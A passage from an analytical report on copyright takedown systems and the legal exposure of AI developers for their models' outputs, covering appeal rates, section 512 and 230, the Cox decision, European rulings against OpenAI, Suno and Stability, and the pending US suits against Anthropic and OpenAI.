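*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms often don't specify which of their rules a user broke. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data, small answers* that the database falls short of its aims, which include letting outsiders scrutinise moderation and monitor the spread of illegal content.

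### Why few people appeal

A low appeal rate could mean that platforms make few mistakes, that users don't care, or that users are afraid to appeal. All three probably contribute.

Most Content ID claims on YouTube leave the video online, so an uploader who wasn't earning money from it has little reason to object. Uploaders object more often when they lose the video itself. In 2025 they contested 9.9 percent of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of this difference may reflect worse complaints, since YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6 percent of the form's requests were false claims of ownership.

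One service told Urban and colleagues that users typically ignored their first two copyright notices but were much keener to respond after the third, which would close their accounts. Ignoring the early notices doesn't show that these users accepted the complaints. Another service said that people were too frightened by the wording of a typical notice to challenge it.

A YouTube user who disputes a claim also risks a strike against their channel. If the copyright owner rejects both the dispute and the appeal, it can file a formal takedown request, which may lead YouTube to remove the video and issue a strike. YouTube closes a channel after three strikes. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner had to sue to keep a video down, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit.

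Jon Penney asked 1,296 people to imagine receiving a copyright complaint. Only 34 percent said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong, and women were less willing than men. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online afterwards. People don't always do what they predict in a survey, but a study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts found a similar, smaller effect. The accounts posted 3.2 percent fewer tweets after a takedown request.

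Some YouTube creators try to avoid copyright claims or contest them outside the official system. Gray and a co-author analysed 144 videos in which creators discussed copyright and how to reduce their risk. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines creators who publish videos challenging the claims against them.

A survey for the French culture ministry found a much higher rate of appeal. Among people who had ever had an upload blocked, 58 percent had challenged the most recent block, and 56 percent of those challenges succeeded, so platforms reversed about a third of the most recent blocks. Much of the gap between this 58 percent and YouTube's 0.51 percent may arise because the survey counted people, while YouTube counts claims, so a company that uploads thousands of videos weighs heavily in YouTube's figures.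 Respondents may also have forgotten minor claims.

Appeals to outside bodies under the Digital Services Act often succeed too. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all removals is probably far lower.

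### What raises or lowers over-removal

Severe penalties seem to matter most when a platform can't easily separate lawful material from unlawful. Craigslist closed its whole personals section because it would have had to work out which ads were covers for prostitution, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. The German fines were also large, but the authorities imposed them for systematic failures, not single posts, which may be why the networks still rejected most complaints.

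Short deadlines leave less time for review, but Germany introduced its deadlines and fines together, so the effect of the deadlines can't be isolated. In the United States, some large services remove material within minutes of a complaint, while section 512 makes a user wait at least ten business days to get it back. In October 2008, a few weeks before the presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign videos after copyright complaints. Some online services told Urban and colleagues that such a delay is especially harmful to political speech.

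Automation has increased the number of mistakes mainly by increasing the number of complaints, and it doesn't seem to make each complaint less accurate. In the 2013 samples, complaints that people sent for themselves raised legal doubts more often than automated ones did. On YouTube, uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of manual claims in 2024 and 0.54 percent of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. However, the automated senders mostly pursued obvious piracy, while people tend to handle the harder cases.

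Appeals can reduce over-removal if they make mistakes expensive for the platform. Fiala and Husovec tested this in an experiment where some participants played hosts and others played creators. Under ordinary notice and takedown, hosts removed too much and creators seldom objected. They then added an independent referee. Creators paid a deposit to challenge a removal, which they got back at the host's expense if they won. Creators objected more often, and hosts made fewer mistakes.

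The fees that platforms pay for outside appeals under the Digital Services Act are a weaker incentive to make accurate decisions, because platforms usually owe them even when their decision was right. The fees do more to encourage platforms to avoid disputes.

Senders have little reason to check their complaints if errors have no consequences for them. In the 2013 data, one enforcement firm, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had shut down the year before. These requests probably did no harm, but they show how little checking some senders did.

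Asking slightly more of people who request removals may discourage wrongful requests. The American provider in the Oxford test asked for a sworn statement before removing the Mill text, although a single provider doesn't prove much. YouTube can impose a stronger penalty by withdrawing a company's access to Content ID, which only 7,626 copyright owners have. It found attempted abuse more than ten times as common on its public web form as on its other removal tools. The threat of losing access may partly explain the difference, but YouTube also chooses who gets Content ID, and it favours large companies with professional staff.

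## Do the platforms' protections cover what a model generates?

The platforms in these studies had some legal protection when users posted something unlawful. A developer would benefit only if that protection also covered material its own model composed. In the United States, section 512 probably doesn't cover such material, and section 230 does so only in some cases. But since *Cox*, developers have less to fear from claims over what their users do. European judges have more readily held developers responsible, though they disagree about whether a good safeguard should excuse a developer.

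### Section 512, condition by condition

Almost any online business counts as a "service provider" under section 512. A chatbot company can register an agent, answer complaints and close the accounts of repeat infringers. But each of the four safe harbours covers infringement arising from one type of activity, and none of those activities is generating material.

| Protected activity | What the statute assumes | Problem for generated output |
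|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Someone else sends the material, and the provider neither selects nor alters it | The model determines the content |
| Caching | Another person has already put the material online | The answer is new |
| Hosting | The provider stores material at a user's direction | The model creates the material before anyone stores it |
| Linking | The provider points to another site that holds the material | The answer itself contains the material |

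The safe harbour for linking could protect a chatbot that links to a pirate lyrics site, but it doesn't cover printing the lyrics.

Developers' best argument for these protections is that they store users' past images because the users want to keep them. Midjourney, which generates images from prompts, has said that Disney and Universal should have sent takedown notices with the web addresses of specific images, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025).

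A court could accept this for displaying images and still reject it for generating them. In the Viacom case, YouTube kept its protection even though it converted, played and recommended videos, but users had uploaded them all. A picture of Elsa doesn't exist on Midjourney's servers until the model generates it. If the studio sues over generating the picture, the infringement it alleges happened before the picture was stored, so it didn't arise from the storage.

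A developer would also have trouble meeting the condition that a host not profit from infringement it can control. Courts require "something more" than the power to delete material before they find control, as Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. One example the Second Circuit gave was a service that gave its member websites detailed instructions on page design and content. A developer that chooses the training data and gives the model standing instructions has at least as much influence over what the model generates.

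Developers would more easily meet the condition that they not know about infringing material, since no employee sees most outputs. But no US court appears to have given a developer the section 512 safe harbour for generated output, and the statute's wording makes it unlikely that one will.

### Section 230 and invented statements

Section 230 protects a service from claims that treat it as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information is a content provider. A chatbot company can easily show that it runs an online service and that a libel claim treats it as a publisher, but it must also show that the words came from someone else.

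In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't suggested this, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, so it is hard to name anyone other than OpenAI as the provider of that content.

Under the usual test, a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes from a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but that it was immune for whatever users chose to write in an open comments box.

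Developers can point to rulings that protect automated processing of other people's information. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that section 230 protected Google and other search engines when they turned scam locksmiths' claims about their locations into pins on a map. A chatbot that accurately quotes a libellous web page does something similar. The argument also works if a user tells a chatbot to write a post calling a named neighbour a thief, because the accusation came from the user.

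The section 230 defense works badly when the model makes something up. The two members of Congress who wrote section 230 have said it doesn't protect generated text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, although his remark has no legal force. A year later, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his image. Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising software had helped to compose them. The judge said it was a disputed question of fact whether the software was a neutral tool or had contributed to the content.

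Some developers haven't used section 230 as a defence. OpenAI didn't rely on it against Walters's claim, which a Georgia court rejected in 2025 partly because the journalist hadn't believed the output. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, argued free speech instead when a mother sued over her son's suicide, and a Florida judge let most of her case continue.

### Who makes the copy in US law?

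Without a safe harbour, a developer's exposure to copyright claims depends on whether the developer or the user made the copy. US courts developed this test for machines much simpler than chatbots.

In 2008 the Second Circuit considered a Cablevision service that let customers record television programmes on the company's equipment. It held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, just as if the recorder had been at home. Cablevision chose which channels to offer but did not control the programmes on them. The judges contrasted this with video on demand, where the company selects each programme beforehand.

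The Ninth Circuit used a similar test in a 2019 case about photographs on Zillow, a property website. Under that test, a copyright owner can establish direct infringement by showing that the site's operator controlled the copying (beyond generally running the site), selected the material, or instigated the copying.

A developer can argue that it resembles Cablevision. The same software answers every prompt, no employee chooses the response, and the user decides whether to ask for song lyrics or a cake recipe. The developer may not know that a given song is in the training data.

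The copyright owner can reply that Cablevision's customers recorded a programme someone else was broadcasting, whereas a chatbot's user may supply only a song's title and get lyrics generated from parameters the developer trained. On this view the developer is closer to a video-on-demand company, although it selected its training material in bulk.

The owner probably has the better argument when a short prompt produces a long passage of lyrics, but the developer does when a user pastes in the lyrics and asks the chatbot to correct the punctuation. Requests like the one for Elsa and Anna fall in between.

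How people use an output may also matter. Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, points out in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* that they can modify it first. But modifying it may not help much if the original output already contains a complete copy, because copyright law covers making a copy as well as publishing one.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox*

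In *Cox*, the defendant plainly hadn't made the copies itself. Subscribers to its internet service exchanged music over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. MarkMonitor, working for Sony and other record companies, tracked the files and sent Cox the 163,148 notices, with the internet addresses of the accounts involved.

Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests. According to Ochoa, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement in 2013 and 2014, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox had already lost its safe harbour because of how it enforced this policy.

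The jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and found that it acted wilfully. It awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had kept serving people it knew would infringe, and ordered a new trial on damages.

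The Supreme Court reversed the remaining finding on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, recognised only two ways to prove the intent that contributory liability requires. A plaintiff can show that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, such as advertising the service for piracy, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

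Both routes to liability come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling the Betamax video recorder, because people could use it lawfully to watch a broadcast later. In 2005 it held Grokster, a file-sharing company, liable because Grokster had courted former users of the banned music service Napster. Thomas's opinion rejected a third route that lower courts had recognised, which made defendants liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

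The record companies objected that this would make the safe harbour pointless, since Congress must have assumed that providers could be liable for ignoring infringers. Thomas replied that section 512 only creates defences.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. She thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because the notices identified connections, not the people using them. A family's account might have several users, a neighbour might know the password, and some connections served whole hospitals, military bases or university residences.

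She also warned that internet providers no longer faced any realistic prospect of secondary liability, regardless of what they knew or whether they acted on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could respond by defining secondary liability in the statute or making some safe harbour conditions compulsory.

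Legal scholars disagree about the decision. Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach and thinks the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a Betamax, whereas Cox could cut off a subscriber at any time. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a George Washington Law Review article, defends the decision for replacing a confused set of lower court rulings with a fairly workable standard.

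### Does *Cox* remove a reason to install safeguards?

In 2007 the Ninth Circuit said that an online service could be liable if it knew about specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" to prevent further damage. Blocking a prompt known to produce a particular song would be one such measure. Under *Cox*, a service that knows about its users' infringement and does nothing isn't contributorily liable on that basis alone.

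A later case against eBay raised the same issue for a marketplace. Lee, a copyright owner, complained about karaoke machines that allegedly contained his songs. eBay apparently removed the listings, but Lee also wanted it to keep similar ones from returning. Goldman reports in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* that the court didn't consider knowingly leaving listings up to be inducement. An output filter provides the kind of prevention Lee wanted, and contributory liability no longer gives a general-purpose service much reason to provide it.

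Developers have been quick to use the *Cox* decision. In August 2026, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft, according to *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Midjourney has also invoked *Cox* against Disney.

The effect on spending depends on how courts decide who made the copy. In the earlier chatbot example, the moderate filter was worth buying once an unlawful output cost the firm about $16. Suppose such an output costs the firm $100 if a court decides that the firm made the copy and nothing if the court blames the user. A firm that expects to be blamed for one output in five faces an average cost of $20 per output and buys the filter. If the firm expects to be blamed for only one in ten, the average falls to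 $10 and the firm doesn't buy it.

Direct infringement, which *Cox* doesn't affect, is therefore the main reason left.

Vicarious liability also survives. The studios suing Midjourney have told the court that the company's motion doesn't address this part of their case, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). A developer can usually control what its service produces, but whether it profits directly from infringement may depend on how it charges. An image service that sells credits earns more from each picture, including the infringing ones. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee for a chatbot can argue, as Cox did successfully, that it earns the same amount whether or not its customers infringe. A copyright owner could try to show in response that customers subscribed because they wanted famous characters. In *Cox*, file-sharing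 made up 13 percent of network traffic, but there was no evidence that customers had chosen the company in order to infringe.

Ochoa expects some courts to find a direct profit where advertising pays for a service. A filter would help protect such a service, though perhaps not completely. In the Napster case, the Ninth Circuit said a company must use its power to police infringement to the fullest extent if it wants to avoid vicarious liability.

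A safeguard can also be evidence of the developer's intentions. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) advises that product design, marketing and internal messages will all matter in claims against AI companies. Grokster's failure to develop a filter counted against it, although the Supreme Court said this failure alone wouldn't have been enough. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour even though it closed very few accounts, so a developer could conclude that a cheap filter that misses a lot is enough to show good intentions.

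Some claims have survived early motions to dismiss, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two, including one against NVIDIA, which allegedly gave customers small programs for downloading The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA said its AI toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the judge looked at the download programs separately and found it plausible that they had none. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company might be safe with a general writing assistant but at risk if it added a button for printing the lyrics of current hits.

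In the other case, a photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and received no response. The judge distinguished this case from Cox's because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. If other courts agree, a developer will have a reason to act on specific complaints, even if it doesn't need to look for infringing outputs on its own.

Ordinary hosts have a stronger reason than AI developers to keep responding to complaints. Ochoa thinks hosts will continue with notice and takedown because section 512 also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, two forms of liability that *Cox* left in place. Developers don't get this protection if the safe harbour doesn't cover their models' output.

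### Munich and London

German judges have been less willing to blame the user, as the Munich rulings against OpenAI and Suno showed. In the OpenAI case, which is still under appeal, the court did dismiss one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

The same court's July 2026 ruling against Suno went further, finding infringement at four stages:

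- copying the songs for training in the United States;
- memorising them in a model available in Germany;
- offering that model to the public;
- producing and delivering the outputs.

The judges spent 30 pages applying American fair use law to Suno's training and decided against the company, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists. They found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. Suno must also pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). An output filter would have addressed only the last of the four infringements.

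The High Court in London took a different view of memorisation when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its Stable Diffusion image models. In November 2025 the judge held that the model wasn't an infringing copy, because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. In the Suno case, by contrast, the Munich court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which can reproduce a work recognisably even though compression has discarded some of the data.

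The court never ruled on the part of Getty's case that most concerns safeguards. Getty claimed that some of the model's outputs copied its photographs, but it dropped this claim during the trial, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those outputs. Blocking a known list of prompts is a fairly cheap safeguard. Getty also dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK.

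Stability largely won the case, but Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with Getty's watermarks. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated. The judge didn't accept that writing a prompt made users solely responsible, since Stability controlled the images used in training.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's highest court is now considering who is responsible for a chatbot's output. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article.

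The publisher Like Company says that Google repeatedly infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on an EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer included details that were not in the article, such as a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide on the Tihany peninsula, and critics who feared for the dolphins.

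Gemini can search the web while it answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the case different from the Munich ones, where the lyrics and tunes came from the models' parameters. Hong reported for Courthouse News that when a judge at the hearing asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might also memorise text, Google's lawyer conceded that this couldn't be completely ruled out but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

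Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. It doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He thinks a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's reproduction right in two situations: if the chatbot got past a paywall or another effective technical barrier to reach the article, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article.

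Google had argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this kind of use. Szpunar rejected that argument and said that paraphrasing an article doesn't automatically make the answer lawful, but he doubted that the dolphin summary infringed. This test protects the publisher's wording, not the accuracy of the news, so an answer full of invented details may be safe under it even if it is useless to the reader.

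According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to counter those uses credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows the "reasonably diligent operator" test in the court's 2021 ruling on video platforms.

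If the judges adopt Szpunar's test, a developer with an effective filter might escape liability for an occasional failure, much as a careful firm does under a negligence rule. Under the Munich rulings, OpenAI was responsible for the nine lyrics because it controlled the model, and a filter that worked most of the time wouldn't have excused the outputs it missed. Even under Szpunar's test, the exemption wouldn't help a service whose business is replacing news articles, however good its filter was.

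A developer would also have to guess what counts as effective. It could instruct the model to keep summaries short, report only facts and link to the source. A reader who wants two sentences about the dolphins may then not need the article, even though the chatbot has copied none of its phrasing. On Szpunar's reasoning, such an answer should be lawful because the test also requires recognisable reuse of the article's expression. A phrase-matching filter could detect copied wording but would miss a close paraphrase.

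The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, has urged the court to be cautious about developing an infringement test for AI outputs. Szpunar wanted the court to leave training for another case. He considered the questions about it hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He would generally allow training under the EU's text and data mining exception, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical questions were provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

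### Does the Digital Services Act reach chatbots?

The Digital Services Act can impose duties on a chatbot company without giving it a host's protection. The exemption for hosts covers information "provided by" a user. If a user uploads a file or publishes a saved conversation, the company stores it much as any host would. But the exemption doesn't naturally cover a verse the model added, for the same reason that section 512 doesn't. Article 17 of the copyright directive doesn't fit either, because it applies to works that users upload.

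The Act's duties depend on the type and size of the service. The Act defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, which can include a written answer. The European Commission lists ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must assess and reduce the risk that the service spreads illegal content, including material that infringes copyright.

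A large social network's duties extend to a chatbot built into it. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that its chatbot, Grok, made of real people. The rules for a smaller chatbot that doesn't search the web are less clear, because it may not count as a host or a search engine for most of what it does.

### The AI Act's copyright code

The EU's AI Act regulates developers more directly. Since August 2025 it has required anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act does not specifically address outputs. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides more detail and gives developers a recognised way to show compliance.

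Most of the code's copyright chapter is about training. Developers who sign it promise not to get round paywalls, to avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent pirates, and to respect machine-readable instructions that tell their web crawlers to stay away. On outputs, they promise to:

- use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way;
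- forbid infringing uses in their terms, or warn users in the documentation if the model is open source.

The promises apply whether the developer runs its own service or supplies the model to a deployer. Signatories must also let copyright owners complain electronically and must deal with complaints within a reasonable time. The code doesn't set a deadline for fixing the model.

The safeguard promise covers only material from the training data, so it doesn't apply to a news article that a chatbot finds on the web while answering, as in *Like Company*. The code also sets no maximum rate of copying and no test for measuring it. One developer might block any long match with a protected text, while another might rely on removing duplicates before training, and both could call their measures proportionate.

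Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still have a copyright policy and show by other means that it is adequate.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

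Signing the code doesn't protect a developer from copyright suits. GEMA could sue a signatory over a song that an excellent filter missed, and under the Munich court's approach it would probably win an injunction. The code influences spending because the Commission can punish a developer for poor safeguards before any songwriter has found a copy.

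## What could the pending US copyright suits cost, and does the cost depend on outputs?

In the United States, lawsuits are the main financial threat to developers, and the largest sums at stake depend on how developers obtained their training data and whether they were allowed to train on it. Outputs directly account for less of the money, but they can influence how a judge views the training.

### What the suits attack

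Copyright owners object to how a developer acquired their works, to the training itself, and to outputs that copy them. Most complaints combine at least two of these objections.

The best-known settlement was over how an AI developer acquired books. Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion later that year. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude repeated their books to users, so a better output filter wouldn't have reduced the settlement.

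Music publishers have since brought similar claims. Concord, Universal and others filed a second suit against Anthropic in January 2026, alleging that it used BitTorrent to download pirated lyrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). In March another publisher, BMG (2026), accused Anthropic of uploading pirated works as well as downloading them.

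The January suit also includes a claim about outputs. Anthropic's lawyers objected that the complaint, which covers about 21,000 works, gave no example of an infringing output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026). They asked Judge Eumi Lee to dismiss this claim and one about the removal of copyright notices from lyrics, but not the claims over downloading and training.

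On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The downloading and training claims against Anthropic presumably survive, since it hadn't challenged them at this stage.

### How the damages add up

A US copyright owner can seek its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and the upper limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Owners generally qualify for statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began.

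The publishers' first suit against Anthropic covers 499 songs. In the litigation against OpenAI, news publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Multiplying by the lowest and highest awards gives these totals:

| Suit | Works | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, first suit | 499 | $374,250 | $74.9 million |
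| BMG v. Anthropic | 493 | $369,750 | $74.0 million |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic, second suit | about 20,000 | $15 million | $3 billion |
| News publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The publishers' second suit seeks more than $3 billion, roughly the maximum for every song. A court is unlikely to award close to $1.62 trillion. Anthropic settled with book authors for about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, four times the minimum. At that rate, the 499 songs would cost $1.5 million and the 10.8 million news works would cost $32 billion. But Anthropic had already lost the argument over its pirated library when it settled, so $3,000 per work may be too high for a case that concerns only training.

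The news total also depends on what counts as a work. The publishers want damages for each article, and OpenAI disputes this. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a court could make a single award for a whole newspaper edition. If an average edition contained 100 of the articles (an invented figure), the 10.8 million works would become 108,000, and the range would fall to between $81 million and $16.2 billion.

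The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the New York court, has counted an album as one work when the owner issued the songs only as an album, but has allowed separate awards for songs the owner also issued individually. News publishers can argue that they publish each article separately online. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles, which could shrink the total further.

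Each award covers all the infringements of a work in the same suit. If Anthropic infringed a song by training on it and again by printing its lyrics, the publishers would still receive one award for that song. Printing the lyrics for a thousand users wouldn't add awards either, although a court might choose a higher figure within the range.

This differs from the simple model, in which the chatbot firm paid L for every unlawful output that escaped. Under statutory damages, the first copy of a song may be expensive, while the next 999 may add almost nothing to the damages. Suppose that without a filter, a chatbot would print each of the 499 songs 1,000 times. A filter that cuts this to ten copies of each song still leaves 499 awards, while one that blocks 400 of the songs completely leaves 99. The second filter saves more in damages, even though it lets through 99,000 copies and the first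 only 4,990.

### The music publishers and Claude

The first suit, filed in October 2023, contains the most detailed claims about outputs. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on direct infringement and fair use. According to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to all 499 songs and received exact or nearly exact copies. Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts and requests for new works. The publishers' linguistics expert found that the outputs overlapped almost word for word with the originals.

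According to PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of these outputs. Anthropic (2024) had already told the court that the publishers caused the outputs they were challenging.

The publishers cite earlier rulings in which a copy delivered to an owner's investigator counted as infringement. If Judge Lee follows those rulings, one successful test per song could be enough for an award. If only copies made for ordinary customers count, the publishers would have to find such copies in Claude's records, and they might find far fewer than 499 songs. A safeguard that stops casual requests but fails against a persistent investigator would be worth much more to Anthropic if only customers' copies count.

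The publishers say Anthropic controlled the copying because it selected the training material and set up the system that delivered the lyrics. They argue that blaming users would punish people for infringements they never requested. They also cite Anthropic's output safeguards, which both sides call guardrails, as proof that it controls what Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

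The publishers had already used the guardrails to argue that Anthropic knew about infringement. In October 2025 Judge Lee let their secondary liability claims proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she accepted at that stage that the guardrails let Anthropic analyse prompts and outputs, and so alerted it to copyrighted material.

Guardrails create evidence for a developer's opponents, but going without them would leave many more infringing lyrics for an investigator to find. Internal records, such as a log of blocked requests, carry a greater risk because they add to the evidence of the developer's knowledge without stopping any more copies.

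The publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night before Anthropic filed its brief on 20 April 2026, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*. The timing suggests *Cox* was one reason, though the ruling didn't change vicarious liability. The output claim now rests entirely on direct infringement. If Judge Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers will probably recover nothing for outputs in this suit.

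Anthropic's other defence is fair use. It says that it collected the lyrics incidentally, as part of text from the web, that it trained on them along with billions of other works, and that this use was transformative, meaning it had a new purpose. The publishers say Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that the model could answer requests for them.

Both sides argue over the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol*. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, and the Court held that this use had much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from. The publishers argue that training Claude on lyrics that it then outputs also has much the same purpose as the originals. Anthropic says it had no particular need for their lyrics, and the publishers respond that it therefore had no justification for copying them.

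On market harm, Anthropic quotes Universal's statement to investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign of AI significantly diluting its royalties. The publishers answer that the legal test is what would happen if the practice became widespread, and they point to the large number of AI-generated songs on streaming services.

Judge Lee heard the motions on 21 October. Law360 reported that she seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use but asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The motions remained undecided after that hearing.

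Her question about categories matters for safeguards. Exact lyrics have the weakest fair use defence and are the easiest outputs to catch by matching text, while lyrics mixed into other writing are harder. Entirely new lyrics may not infringe copyright, but the publishers rely on them as evidence that training harms the market for songs.

Even the maximum award in this case, $74.9 million, would be small for Anthropic, at about 0.02 percent of the company's value, which the publishers put at $380 billion. A ruling on training would matter more because the same judge is hearing the second suit, which involves 20,000 songs.

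### The news publishers and ChatGPT

In April 2025, the federal courts combined a dozen suits against OpenAI, some of which also name Microsoft, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, other news publishers and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted books and articles is fair use. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, and the motions were still pending the following week.

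OpenAI says its output is extremely rarely a word-for-word copy of a work or a long passage of one. Its expert found 24 instances in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

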